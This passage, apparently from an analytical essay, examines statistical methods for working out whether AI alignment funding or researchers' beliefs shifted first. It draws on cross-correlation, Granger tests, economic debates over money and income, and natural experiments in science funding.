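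The study is good evidence that new people can redirect a subfield, but it measured publications, not beliefs. Former collaborators may have published less because they had lost a colleague, without changing their beliefs. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine. Alignment is much smaller, and most of its newcomers arrived while its leading researchers were still there. A similar comparison for alignment would need many sudden departures from separate subfields, but McAleese's list contains only three closures, all in the same year.

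## Estimating which series moved first

An analyst can estimate whether money or output moved first by shifting one series until it best matches the other, dating the point at which each one turns, or testing whether past values of one help to predict the other. When researchers shifted grants against papers across all of computer science, the order varied by topic. AI safety has too few yearly totals for a firm answer, and whether money appears to lead or follow papers depends on whose money the analyst counts.

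### Shifting one series against the other

Cross-correlation measures how well two series match when one of them moves earlier or later. Let xₜ be funding in year t and yₜ the number of papers in year t. The analyst first standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts dollars and papers on the same scale. If x̂ₜ and ŷₜ are the standardised values, the match at a shift of k years is:

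C(k) = Σ x̂ₜ ŷₜ₊ₖ

The sum (Σ) covers every year t for which both values exist. The estimated lag is the value of k that makes C(k) largest. If this k is positive, papers followed funding, and if it is negative, papers came first.

Suppose funding is $10 million in every year of an eight-year series except the third ($40 million) and the fourth ($20 million). Researchers publish 10 papers in every year except the fifth (40) and the sixth (20). C(k) is −2.0 with no shift, 0.75 at one year, 7.5 at two years and 0.25 at three, so the estimated lag is two years. The lag is clear here because each invented series has one sharp peak, but real series often rise without peaking.

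### Grants and papers in computer science

In *Who Leads Whom* (2010), Shi, Nallapati and colleagues used cross-correlation to test whether grants come before publications. They collected about 471,000 abstracts of computer-science publications and about 17,000 abstracts of successful proposals to the US National Science Foundation, mostly from 1991 to 2008. They then ran a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each abstract as a mixture of those topics, for example 70 percent cryptography and 30 percent networks.

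A topic's share in a given year is its average portion across that year's abstracts:

Share of topic j in year t = Σ θ(d, j) / nₜ

Here θ(d, j) is the portion of abstract d that concerns topic j, nₜ is the number of abstracts in year t, and the sum runs over those abstracts. Shi and colleagues calculated the shares separately for papers and grants, standardised them, and shifted the paper curve in time until it best fitted the grant curve.

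| Topic | Best-fitting order |
|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | Papers 3 years before grants |
| Security and cryptography | Papers 2 years before grants |
| Mobile networks | Same time |
| Data structures | Same time |
| Neural networks | Grants 3 years before papers |

Grants led in 67 of the 150 topics, papers led in 49, and the two moved together in 34. If grants and papers had been equally likely to lead in each of the other 116 topics, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time.

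The estimates stayed much the same when Shi and colleagues changed the number of topics or used a different measure of fit. But they gave no margin of error for any topic, and shifting two curves always produces some best fit, even when the curves are barely related. In one topic, a family of machine-learning methods called kernel machines, the share of papers rose while the share of grants fell. They had also not yet tested the method on series whose order was already known. A later method, *LeadLag LDA*, tracks the spread of new words instead of the popularity of topics. In a test of this kind, its simpler version recovered the accepted order between conference papers and journal articles.

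The dates also make grants look early relative to research, because a paper appears some time after the research it reports. Hu, Dong and colleagues estimate that peer review takes from three months to a year and a half in *A Lead-Lag Analysis of the Topic Evolution Patterns for Preprints and Publications*. Dating every paper 18 months earlier would halve the three-year lead of neural-network grants and extend the two-year lead of security papers to three and a half years. Research would also come first in some topics where papers and grants seemed to move together.

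A fixed correction for publication delay may still be wrong. Hu and colleagues compared 117,913 astrophysics preprints on arXiv with 166,191 journal articles from 1992 to 2011, and found that topics lost popularity much earlier in the journals. If journals simply published the same research later, topics would also have declined later in them.

Alignment research is a small part of computer science, but its topics also have different histories. If grants came three years before papers in interpretability and three years after them in evaluations, a combined series might show no lag, which would be wrong for both. An analyst should therefore estimate the order for each agenda before estimating it for the whole field.

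*A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with arXiv paper counts for individual agendas and finds that the two rarely move together. Grants for AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is misaligned) appear in 2021, before the number of papers on it rises sharply. The paper's figure for interpretability, where research attention is described as about 37 times ahead of funding, is a ratio of papers to dollars relative to the field's average, so it doesn't show which came first. The ratio also depends on a total of only $1.04 million in interpretability grants. Open Philanthropy gave one group, EleutherAI, $2.6 million for interpretability in November 2023, so the grant data must be missing a lot.

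### False matches between rising series

Suppose funding grows by 20 percent a year and the number of papers by 50 percent, for unrelated reasons. The logarithms of both series are straight lines, and any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1, however far the analyst shifts one of them. The formula for C(k) above does not recalculate the means for each shift, so the best fit would always be at a shift of zero, and the two series would appear to move together.

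Real counts have almost the same problem. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives yearly totals for safety papers and for all accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Between 2019 and 2025, the logarithms of these two series have a correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 at every shift from two years early to two years late. An analyst who tried only one shift could conclude from a nearly perfect match that safety research followed the growth of machine learning by two years or preceded it by two years, depending on the shift.

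Comparing growth rates removes most of this effect. The correlation between the two series' yearly growth rates is 0.53 with no shift, −0.11 if safety papers follow by a year, and 0.71 if they lead by a year. None of these correlations is statistically significant, which would require a value above about 0.81 with six pairs of values or about 0.88 with five.

Like trends, serial dependence can make unrelated series look related. If one high year tends to follow another, a series contains less independent information than its length suggests. *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* (2022) shows that the chance of a large false correlation depends on the strength of this dependence as well as on the number of observations. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) cites earlier work in which ordinary regression found significant relationships between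 unrelated series that fluctuated slowly around a trend.

The usual remedy is prewhitening, as described in *The statistical and dynamic modeling of the first part of the 2013-2014* (2024), a study of the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. The analyst predicts one series from its own past and keeps only the prediction errors, then filters the other series with the same formula and correlates the two results at different time shifts. The study says this removes dependence on anything else, which is too strong. Past values of the funding and paper series would not have predicted the effects of ChatGPT's release, so those effects would remain in both filtered series and could still make them correlate.

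### Finding the turning point

Instead of matching whole curves, an analyst can estimate when each one changed direction or speed. A simple model fits two straight lines that meet at an unknown date:

yₜ = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T) + eₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the number of papers in year t, a is the starting level, b is the growth rate before the turning point T, c is the change in growth at T, and eₜ is the error. The term max(0, t − T) is zero until the turning point and then equals the number of years since. The analyst tries each possible T and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

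For safety papers at the three conferences from 2019 to 2025, the best-fitting turning point is 2022, with squared errors of 0.244, but 2023 fits almost as well, at 0.245. Leaving out 2019, which had only nine safety papers, makes 2022 clearly better (0.075 against 0.178). A turning point in 2022 means faster growth began between the 2022 and 2023 conferences. ICLR 2023 submissions closed two months before ChatGPT's release, so some of that growth may be unrelated to ChatGPT.

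Defining the turning point as the year of fastest growth gives a later date, 2024, when the number of papers grew by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.1 in 2023 and 2.0 in 2025. The date also depends on which papers are counted. ETO, whose data then ended in 2023, found an especially big jump that year. In the arXiv counts from *A genealogy of AI safety*, papers on human feedback and related methods grew fastest in 2023 (from 43 to 275), safety papers as a whole in 2024 (from 890 to 2,191), and interpretability papers in 2025 (from 257 to 657). A funder that made all its grants in 2024 would have moved after the human feedback papers, at the same time as safety papers as a whole, and before the interpretability papers.

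### Safety papers and safety money

The choice of money series can reverse the apparent order. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* puts Open Philanthropy's technical grants, excluding evaluations, at $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analysis's rounded percentages imply a lower 2022 figure, about $45 million, but 2022 is still the highest of the three years. Safety papers at the conferences grew fastest in 2024, so money appears to lead by two years.

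Total giving suggests the opposite, that papers moved first. In a comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese estimated funding for 2024 at $111 million. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting. Giving grew fastest in 2025, a year after papers did. In absolute terms, papers rose most in 2025 (among complete years) and giving is expected to rise most in 2026, so papers still lead by a year. The bulletin's wider coverage explains part of the jump in giving, but probably not most of it, because the figure for Open Philanthropy alone rose from $64 million in 2024 to $409 million in 2025, when it was listed under its new name.

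The two-year lead for money depends on comparing the year funding peaked with the year the number of papers grew fastest, since the number of papers has not yet peaked. Using the year of fastest growth for both would put money seven years ahead, because *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017. Most of that rise was a single $30 million grant to OpenAI.

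The peak year for funding also varies between datasets. The same source puts Open Philanthropy's peak in 2021, at $81.7 million, which would make money lead papers by three years instead of two. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it lists $42.3 million in 2023 and $24.0 million in 2024, while Manifund, using figures from the fund's own website, lists $33 million and $41 million. The fund's peak is therefore 2023 in one dataset and 2024 in the other, possibly because the compilers assigned some funding rounds to different years.

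Publication delay changes the gap by months or years. The table keeps the funding dates fixed and moves the papers' date back by two delays discussed earlier, about seven months from submission to conference and 16 months from the start of a project.

| Date used for papers | Gap after Open Philanthropy's 2022 peak | Gap before the 2025 rise in all giving |
|---|---|---|
| Conference (2024) | 24 months | 12 months |
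| Submission (7 months earlier) | 17 months | 19 months |
| Start of project (16 months earlier) | 8 months | 28 months |

Correcting only the papers' dates makes research look earlier and so weakens the case that money moved first. But funders also start work on grants before they award them. If the 2022 grants took Open Philanthropy six months to arrange, the shortest gap in the middle column would grow from 8 months to 14.

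Neither comparison measures the beliefs of researchers or funders, and neither isolates prosaic research. The numbers in both would be the same whether researchers changed their minds about prosaic alignment in 2020 or in 2025.

### Granger's test needs a longer series

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test of whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. To apply it to funding and papers, the analyst first predicts the growth of papers from its own past, then adds past growth in funding:

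Without funding: yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

With funding: yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the growth rate of papers in year t, xₜ is the growth rate of funding, p is the number of past years included, and eₜ is the prediction error. The analyst chooses the numbers a, b₁ to bₚ and c₁ to cₚ to make the squared errors as small as possible, separately for each equation. Adding funding can never make the fit worse, so the test measures whether it improves the fit by more than chance would:

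F = [(R₀ − R₁) / p] / [R₁ / (n − 2p − 1)]

R₀ is the sum of squared errors without funding, R₁ is the sum with funding, and n is the number of years used. A large F means past funding helps predict papers, but it does not show that funding caused them. The analyst then swaps the two series to see whether papers help predict funding. Both tests can give a large F, for example if grants produce papers and good papers attract more grants.

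Eight yearly counts give seven growth rates. The first has no earlier rate to predict it from, so even with p = 1 only six are left to predict. The fuller equation estimates three numbers, a, b₁ and c₁, from those six observations. At the usual 5 percent level, F would then have to exceed 10.1, which means that past funding would have to eliminate 77 percent of the squared error. Dropping 2026, whose count lacks NeurIPS, raises the requirement to 90 percent. Even with 2026 included, using two past years of each series would leave five observations to estimate five numbers, so the equation would fit perfectly whatever the data are and no test would be possible.

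Including only one past year would also miss much of the delay between funding and publication. A grant awarded in 2022 may pay for a project that starts in 2023 and produces a conference paper in 2024.

Seven yearly totals are barely enough to establish a simple trend. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's annual AI grants from 2015 to 2021 and found an average rise of $9.3 million a year. But the p-value was 0.114, and the standard error implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. Seven years of data are far less adequate for a Granger test, which has to separate the effect of funding from the existing growth in papers.

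The F-test for Granger's method can be biased even when the series are long. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) reports that dependence between successive values causes this bias, and that prewhitening does not cure it. Prewhitening can still reduce false correlations, as in the 2022 work on serial dependence. A safer way to get the F-test's probabilities is to simulate many pairs of unrelated series with the same serial dependence and see how large F becomes by chance.

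### What monthly records could add

Yearly totals can hide the order of events or exaggerate the time between them. A grant made in January 2022 and a paper published that December fall in the same year, so the totals don't show that the grant came 11 months earlier. If the grant had been made in December 2021 and the paper published the next month, they would appear a year apart. An apparent two-year lead could range from about 13 months (December 2022 to January 2024) to 35 (January 2022 to December 2024).

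Monthly dates are more useful than yearly ones for events around ChatGPT. A yearly table groups all of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants with ChatGPT's release at the end of November, even though about 35 percent of that year's AI-risk funding came from the deep-learning grant in April and the Redwood Research grant in August. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records another $5.16 million awarded in November. Staff had almost certainly decided on that grant before ChatGPT came out, though the exact award date is unknown.

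Researchers could also match dated grants to particular people. For example, Open Philanthropy supported David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, in April 2022 and later gave the university $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. They could compare the dates of both grants with the date Bau began publishing on that subject.

Anyone can download Manifund's grant database, Trace, which would make it easier to assemble a monthly series of grant totals. However, AI systems assigned most of its cause labels, and some entries are guesses at a funder's total giving. An analyst would have to leave out guesses that cover a whole year and report how much money that excluded.

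Alignment Forum posts are the best available source for a monthly belief series because they have exact dates and little publication delay. The analyst would code each author's stated position as described earlier, separately from the post's topic. Monthly figures would be noisy. If 30 relevant authors posted in a month and were evenly divided on a claim, the share endorsing it would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

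Averaging over several months would reduce this noise but could move the turning point. An average of the current month and the previous 11 is centred five and a half months in the past, so a change appears about that much later than it happened. If an analyst smoothed beliefs this way but not grants, money would seem to lead by almost half a year even if both had changed on the same day. An average centred on each month avoids this shift.

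Eight years of monthly data would make a Granger test possible. They give 95 growth rates, and if the test used one past month of each series, funding would need to eliminate only about 4 percent of the squared error to pass the test. But a grant takes much longer than a month to lead to a paper. If the test used 12 past months, funding would need to eliminate a little over a quarter of the squared error.

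Monthly data also contain less information than the number of months suggests. If the correlation between successive months is r for one series and s for the other, the number of independent observations for estimating the correlation between them is approximately:

Effective number = N × (1 − rs) / (1 + rs)

With N = 96 months and r = s = 0.9, the effective number of observations is only about 10. Using growth rates would usually reduce the dependence between months, but grants vary in size and timing, and a growth rate from a month with no grants is undefined. It may therefore be better to treat each major grant or call for proposals as a separate event and compare what the same authors wrote in the months before and after it.

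### Checks for a credible estimate

An analyst can choose among four paper series, four money series and two definitions of a turning point. These give 32 possible estimates, enough to find almost any order. A credible comparison would choose its main combination in advance and publish the results of the others beside it. It would use at least one narrow and one broad definition of alignment research, and would count technical grants separately from governance and training. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024 range from $28 million for technical research through October to McAleese's $64 million for AI safety generally. Giving appears to fall from his 2023 figure of $46 million if the analyst uses the lower estimate, and to rise if they use the higher one.

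The analyst should also report the level, growth rate and share of each series, since these can turn in different years. Funding estimates change after publication. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's expected 2026 giving at $350 million, and Manifund has since reduced the estimate to $200 million. The analyst should therefore not use expected spending to date a turning point.

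The estimated lag needs a range, and one way to calculate it is to divide the prediction errors from a fitted model into blocks of, say, six months and draw blocks at random to build a thousand artificial histories. Keeping whole blocks preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring months, as long as the analyst draws the same blocks for both series. The analyst then estimates the lag in each artificial history and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the estimates. If the estimate is that beliefs led by four months, but the range runs from money leading by three months to beliefs leading by eleven, the order is still unknown. The calculation should also vary the publication delay, because it is also uncertain.

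A comparison topic would help separate the effects of alignment funding from changes throughout AI research. Papers on AI ethics are one candidate, since Silva has already classified them by year at the same ten conferences as the safety papers. If ethics and safety papers accelerated at the same time, growth at the conferences or interest in ChatGPT would be a more likely explanation than safety grants. If only safety papers accelerated, soon after new grants, the case that money moved first would be stronger. But the two topics compete for some of the same researchers. If ethics researchers moved into safety, ethics would slow down because safety was growing, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the grants. A second comparison topic that shares few researchers with safety, such as computer vision, would show how much this mattered.

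## What the order of events can and cannot establish

An analyst could make every correction described so far, know that alignment funding turned towards prosaic work exactly eight months before researchers' stated beliefs did, and still not know whether the funding changed anyone's mind. Economists had a similar argument in the 1960s about whether changes in the money supply (cash and bank deposits) cause booms and recessions.

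### Tobin's two economies

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found that the US money supply tended to turn before national income did, which seemed to support their view that money drove the economy. James Tobin (1969), in *Money and Income*, tested this inference by building two model economies. In one of them, money turns before income even though it has no effect on income.

In this model, the central bank supplies as much money as people want to hold. People want to hold more money when their incomes are higher and when they own more financial wealth, much of which is government bonds. During a slump, tax revenue falls, so the government borrows more and people accumulate its bonds quickly. During a boom, the government borrows less, and new company bonds do not make up the difference. Wealth therefore grows fastest when income is low.

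A simplified version shows how this puts money ahead. Let income y rise and fall around its trend every 48 months, with t counting the months. Wealth w rises while income is below trend and falls while income is above it. If money m depends equally on both:

y = sin(2πt / 48)

w = cos(2πt / 48)

m = y + w

Money peaks in month 6 and income peaks in month 12. Someone with only the two curves would see money turn six months before income in every cycle, and might conclude that money caused income to turn.

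Tobin's other model follows Friedman's theory, so money drives income. People decide how much money to hold by looking at their long-run income, which they revise only slightly when current income changes. If they revise it by a tenth of any change, a 1 percent increase in the money supply has to raise current income by about 10 percent before people want to hold the extra money. Income therefore reacts almost at once, and money leads it only briefly. At a conference in 1969, Tobin concluded that timing "is no evidence about causation whatsoever", because the timing Friedman and Schwartz had observed matched the model in which money had no effect on income.

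Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, thinks Tobin goes too far. He points out that the long lead in Tobin's model requires people to want less money during a boom, which is unusual, and that the lead would disappear if the government's deficit were small, as it was for most of US history. He also argues that because most effects come after their causes, a fairly long lead is some evidence of causation when there are independent reasons to expect the leading series to matter. These objections weaken Tobin's model as a description of the American economy. Tobin's logical point still holds, because one consistent example is enough to show that the leading series need not be the cause.

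Cagan also warns about comparing a growth rate with a level. In a smooth wave, the growth rate peaks a quarter of a cycle before the level does. An analyst who compared growth in alignment grants with the level of belief could therefore conclude that money moved first even if grants and beliefs rose and fell together.

The absence of a lead can be just as misleading. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* gives examples in which money steadies the economy although past values of money do not help predict output. Similarly, a foundation might support theorists whenever their other income ran out. The number of theorists would stay constant while the foundation's grants rose and fell, so the two series would look unrelated even though many theorists would have left without the grants.

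### Anticipation and common causes

Money can influence people before anyone pays it, if they expect it. The economist Nicholas Kaldor supposedly joked that he had discovered the cause of Christmas, after noticing that the money supply surges in December (*HET Website's The Money-Income Causality Debate*). Christmas causes the surge, because people expect to spend more over the holiday.

An alignment researcher might hear in June that a foundation plans to fund evaluations, and publish an essay in August on why evaluations matter. The foundation publishes its call for proposals in October and pays the researcher in March. The researcher's stated belief comes two months before the call and seven months before the payment, even though they would not have written the essay without the prospect of a grant.

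A common cause can make either beliefs or money move first, even when researchers and grantmakers have not influenced each other. If a new model convinces both groups on the same day, beliefs will seem to lead, because writing an essay takes less time than making a grant. If its developer had shown the model privately to the grantmakers a year earlier, money would have moved first.

In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims used Granger's test and found that money helped to predict income but income did not help to predict money. When he added interest rates and prices in 1980, interest rates accounted for most of the effect on postwar output that he and others had attributed to money. His earlier result may therefore have come from leaving out interest rates. A comparison of alignment beliefs and grants that left out the performance of AI models could go wrong in the same way.

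Several model releases would be more informative than one. If funding rose at about the same interval after each impressive release, including those that didn't change researchers' beliefs, the releases would explain the funding better than the beliefs do. Beliefs would be the better explanation if funding rose only when they had changed.

### Feedback

Beliefs and money can also cause each other. Suppose 20 researchers favour a prosaic agenda and a foundation gives $100,000 a year for each supporter. Every $200,000 brings in one more person, who comes to share the view. The number of supporters then grows by half each year and reaches about 152 after five years.

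Belief came first in this example, and there would have been no grants without the original 20 researchers. But without the grants, there would still be only 20 supporters. A defender of the evidence-first explanation could correctly say that belief started the process, and a critic that money produced most of the growth, but the order of events establishes only the first claim.

Cagan argues that a single episode can never show whether money mainly influences business activity or the reverse, and that this is why Friedman and Schwartz studied a century of episodes. In 1914, for example, the United States had a banking panic, but a 1908 law let banks issue emergency notes. The money supply did not fall much, and no severe recession followed. The case suggests that panics alone do not explain why money and business activity usually fall together.

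For alignment, the nearest equivalent would be an agenda that won over many researchers but attracted little funding. Money would look less important if that agenda kept growing anyway, and more important if it stalled while similar agendas with funding grew. However, there are only a few agendas to compare, and many share funders and researchers, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate fields would.

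### Hidden beliefs

People sometimes hold a view for years before they think it is safe or useful to express it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting a position that differs from one's private view. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

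In Kuran's model, a person with private preference x chooses a public preference y to maximise:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is how much supporting y publicly benefits the person's reputation, and it grows with the number of people who already support y. N is the benefit of being honest, and it shrinks as y moves further from x. When few people oppose a government, even those who hate it may gain more by praising it. If a small event leads some of them to speak out, opposition becomes safer, so others join and make it safer still. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989 and argued that people who hid their views had misled one another about how many of them wanted change.

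Suppose ten researchers at an institute all privately doubt its theoretical agenda. The two boldest will each say so once one colleague has. Of the other eight, one is waiting for two colleagues to speak, the next for three, and so on up to nine, so nobody speaks. Then one of the boldest receives a grant for prosaic work, no longer needs the institute's approval, and publishes her doubts. The other bold researcher follows, and soon all ten have spoken.

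Suppose ten researchers privately favored prosaic research, and a small grant led them to say so. An analyst with perfect dates would see a grant followed by ten apparent conversions, although the money changed only what the researchers said. Pressure could also lead researchers to hide their doubts about prosaic methods while applying to AI companies.

It is unclear how much of this happens in alignment. Kuran was writing about governments that could jail their opponents, and a researcher who criticises an agenda risks far less. AE Studio's respondents guessed their colleagues' ratings of agendas accurately in early 2024, which makes a large hidden disagreement at that time less likely but is not evidence about 2021. Kuran's model also takes private preferences as given, so it cannot show whether money changes them.

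Confidential surveys would let an analyst compare people's private answers with their signed statements. If private answers had changed years earlier, a sudden public turn would mostly reflect people feeling free to speak. Kuran's account of Iran also implies that the people with the strongest private attachment to the old position should switch last, which a confidential panel survey could check. Essays written afterwards are poor evidence. Kuran argues that a revolution exposes so many hidden grievances that a writer can find support for almost any explanation.

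### Funders have beliefs too

Grantmakers form their own views about how hard alignment is and which research would help, and they usually revise those views before they change what they fund. Suppose a grantmaker becomes convinced of the prosaic approach in 2021 and in 2022 funds a sceptical researcher, who becomes convinced in 2023. The grantmaker's belief came before the money, but the researcher's came after it. Two people who disagree about whether belief or money came first could therefore both be right, if one is thinking of grantmakers and the other of researchers.

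Coefficient Giving's expansion in 2025 may have followed this pattern, since its staff say they saw empirical safety work becoming more tractable before they funded more of it. Nobody has shown whether the applicants already agreed, were persuaded by the same evidence, or changed their minds because funding was available.

A survey of the whole field could easily miss the funder's change of mind. If three grantmakers and 300 researchers answered, the grantmakers would make up about 1 percent of the sample, although they might control most of the philanthropic money. Bensinger's 2021 survey invited staff at Open Philanthropy along with researchers, so repeating it would mix the two groups unless the organisers reported them separately. A survey could also miss a change of mind among company leaders who set a research strategy and hire people to carry it out.

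Researchers may also have shaped the funder's beliefs. Grantmakers read researchers' drafts and ask them for advice, and some used to be researchers themselves. A few researchers may persuade a foundation, whose grants then lead many others to change their views or join the field. To trace this, an analyst would need to track beliefs over time separately for grantmakers, the researchers who advise them, and grantees. Internal memos and drafts of calls for proposals would date a grantmaker's views better than published explanations of grants, which staff may write after the decision.

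Comparing grantees with other researchers could help separate the explanations. If new evidence persuaded the grantees, unfunded researchers who saw it should have changed their views about as much. If the grantmaker's arguments persuaded them, applicants who had long discussions with the grantmaker but received no money should also have changed their views about as much. A change found only among people who received money would be better evidence that the money influenced their views.

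### What order can rule out

An effect cannot come before its cause. If a researcher stated a view before anyone had paid for related work, and before the researcher could have expected anyone to, funding did not cause that view. Funding may still have mattered later, by spreading the view to other people or by allowing its supporters to stay in the field while people with different views left.

Christiano's 2016 essay comes close to meeting this standard, since it predates Open Philanthropy's large grant for alignment work on deep learning by more than five years. But Open Philanthropy had funded CHAI three months before the essay, and Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. Neither grant was specifically for the prosaic approach, and Christiano was already writing about aligning machine-learning systems in 2015, so money probably did not lead him to his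 view. A critic could still call either grant "related", so the analyst should define related money before looking at the dates, for example as grants or jobs for the same agenda that were open to the person in question.

The order of events can also rule out some causes of funding. If a foundation commits money before researchers change their minds, that change cannot have caused the commitment, although private doubts or the foundation's forecast of the field's direction might have.

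### Making expected money testable

A defender of the money-first explanation can answer any early statement of belief by saying that the author expected money. Sometimes this is true. But if the defender doesn't have to name the money or explain how the author knew about it, no set of dates could count against the explanation.

The claim that expected money changed beliefs can be tested if it specifies which money people expected, when they could have learned about it and who needed it most. If the claim is true, beliefs should change after the news and not before, and more among people who depend on the money. Cagan doubts that expectations create long leads even in financial markets, because people forecast badly. An expected grant is therefore a plausible reason for an essay published two months before a call for proposals, but a poor one for an essay published five years before.

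*Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) shows that researchers can test such a claim. In February 2025, US agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), began enforcing lists of unwanted words, such as "diversity" and "climate change", in grant applications and agency documents. The rules did not apply to economists' working papers. Rohner and colleagues compared papers from universities that relied heavily on NSF money with those from universities that relied on it less.

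The two groups had followed similar trends before the lists appeared. Afterwards, the share of papers using a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the more reliant universities, relative to the others. The estimate barely changed when Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that credited NSF funding. Comparisons between groups that the policy should not have affected, such as British universities with more and less public research funding, showed no significant difference.

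This is good evidence that researchers adjust their work to the money they expect to receive or lose. It is weaker evidence that individuals changed what they wrote, because the drop was smaller when the study followed the same authors (4.6 points) and just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059). The lists were a political threat as well as a financial one, and the study measured the content of papers, not beliefs.

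A study of alignment researchers could use the date of a major call for proposals. It would compare researchers whose funding was about to run out with those who had several years of secure funding left. If the prospect of money affects what people say, those about to lose their funding should move further towards the advertised agenda in the following months. If both groups moved equally, or had already moved before anyone outside the funder knew about the call, expected money would be a poor explanation.

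The main obstacle is that the field is small. Rohner and colleagues' central estimate used 10,030 papers. With 600 equally noisy observations, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, so the test would detect only a very large effect. The test also cannot address the claim that everyone vaguely expected prosaic work to pay well someday. That version of the claim predicts no difference between any two groups, so it should carry little weight.

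### Outside shocks and the cost of a new topic

Funding sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to research. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety in 2022, lost its money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. An analyst could compare researchers who lost promised grants with similar researchers who had other funders. If money sustains beliefs, those who lost grants should have become less committed to the agendas the grants supported. A simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of losing money from that of ChatGPT, which came out the same month. Comparing the two groups would help because both saw ChatGPT. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and replacement grants would make any effect look smaller.

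Even a clear order of events would not show how much money it takes to redirect a researcher. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined NIH grants reserved for narrow topics and found that biomedical scientists required substantial expected funding to change direction even slightly. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a 30 percent change in a scientist's research would cost roughly $4 million. Scientists who won these grants moved towards the advertised topic, but the effect faded after four or five years. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how closely the topic matched their previous work than on the amount of money offered.

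If alignment researchers were as hard to redirect as biomedical scientists, ordinary grants would mostly support people who already favoured the topic. The Long-Term Future Fund's 141 payments in 2023 and early 2024 averaged about $38,000, roughly a hundredth of Myers's figure. The comparison is crude, because biomedical scientists often have laboratories and staff to redirect, while many alignment researchers are newcomers with little invested in any topic. Company salaries can also be far larger than these grants. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* that funded scientists' work became more similar to the grant's topic than matched researchers' work did. The effect was largest for a US energy programme that recruited people from outside the field. Alignment funders also try to attract outsiders, so they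 may redirect more research than Myers's estimate suggests, though neither study measured what scientists believed.

### What particular observations would show

The table assumes that the dates are accurate and that the analyst chose the comparison in advance.

| Observation | What it would count against | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher states a view before related money was available or foreseeable | Money as the origin of that person's view | Whether money spread the view or kept its supporters in the field |
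| Grants turn before researchers' stated beliefs | Researchers' later change of mind as the cause of those grants | Whether the grants changed minds, or evidence reached funders first |
| Beliefs and grants both turn within weeks of a model's release | Either one as the cause of the other's initial turn | Whether money later amplified the change in belief |
| Grantmakers change their minds first and grantees last | Grantees' beliefs as the source of the funder's | Whether money, evidence or the funder's arguments persuaded the grantees |
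| Signed statements change but confidential answers do not | A change in private belief at that time | Why people began to speak differently |
| The field's average belief changes but individuals' views do not | Persuasion of existing researchers | Whether newcomers joined because of evidence or money |
| After a call for proposals, researchers who need funding change their statements more than those with secure funding | Evidence alone as the explanation | Whether their private beliefs changed too |
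| Researchers who lost FTX money keep their views as often as similar researchers who did not | Continued funding as necessary to sustain those views | Whether money created the views, or other funders replaced the grants |
| Neither series leads the other | A large, consistent delay between them | Whether they influence each other quickly, or funders offset changes in other support |
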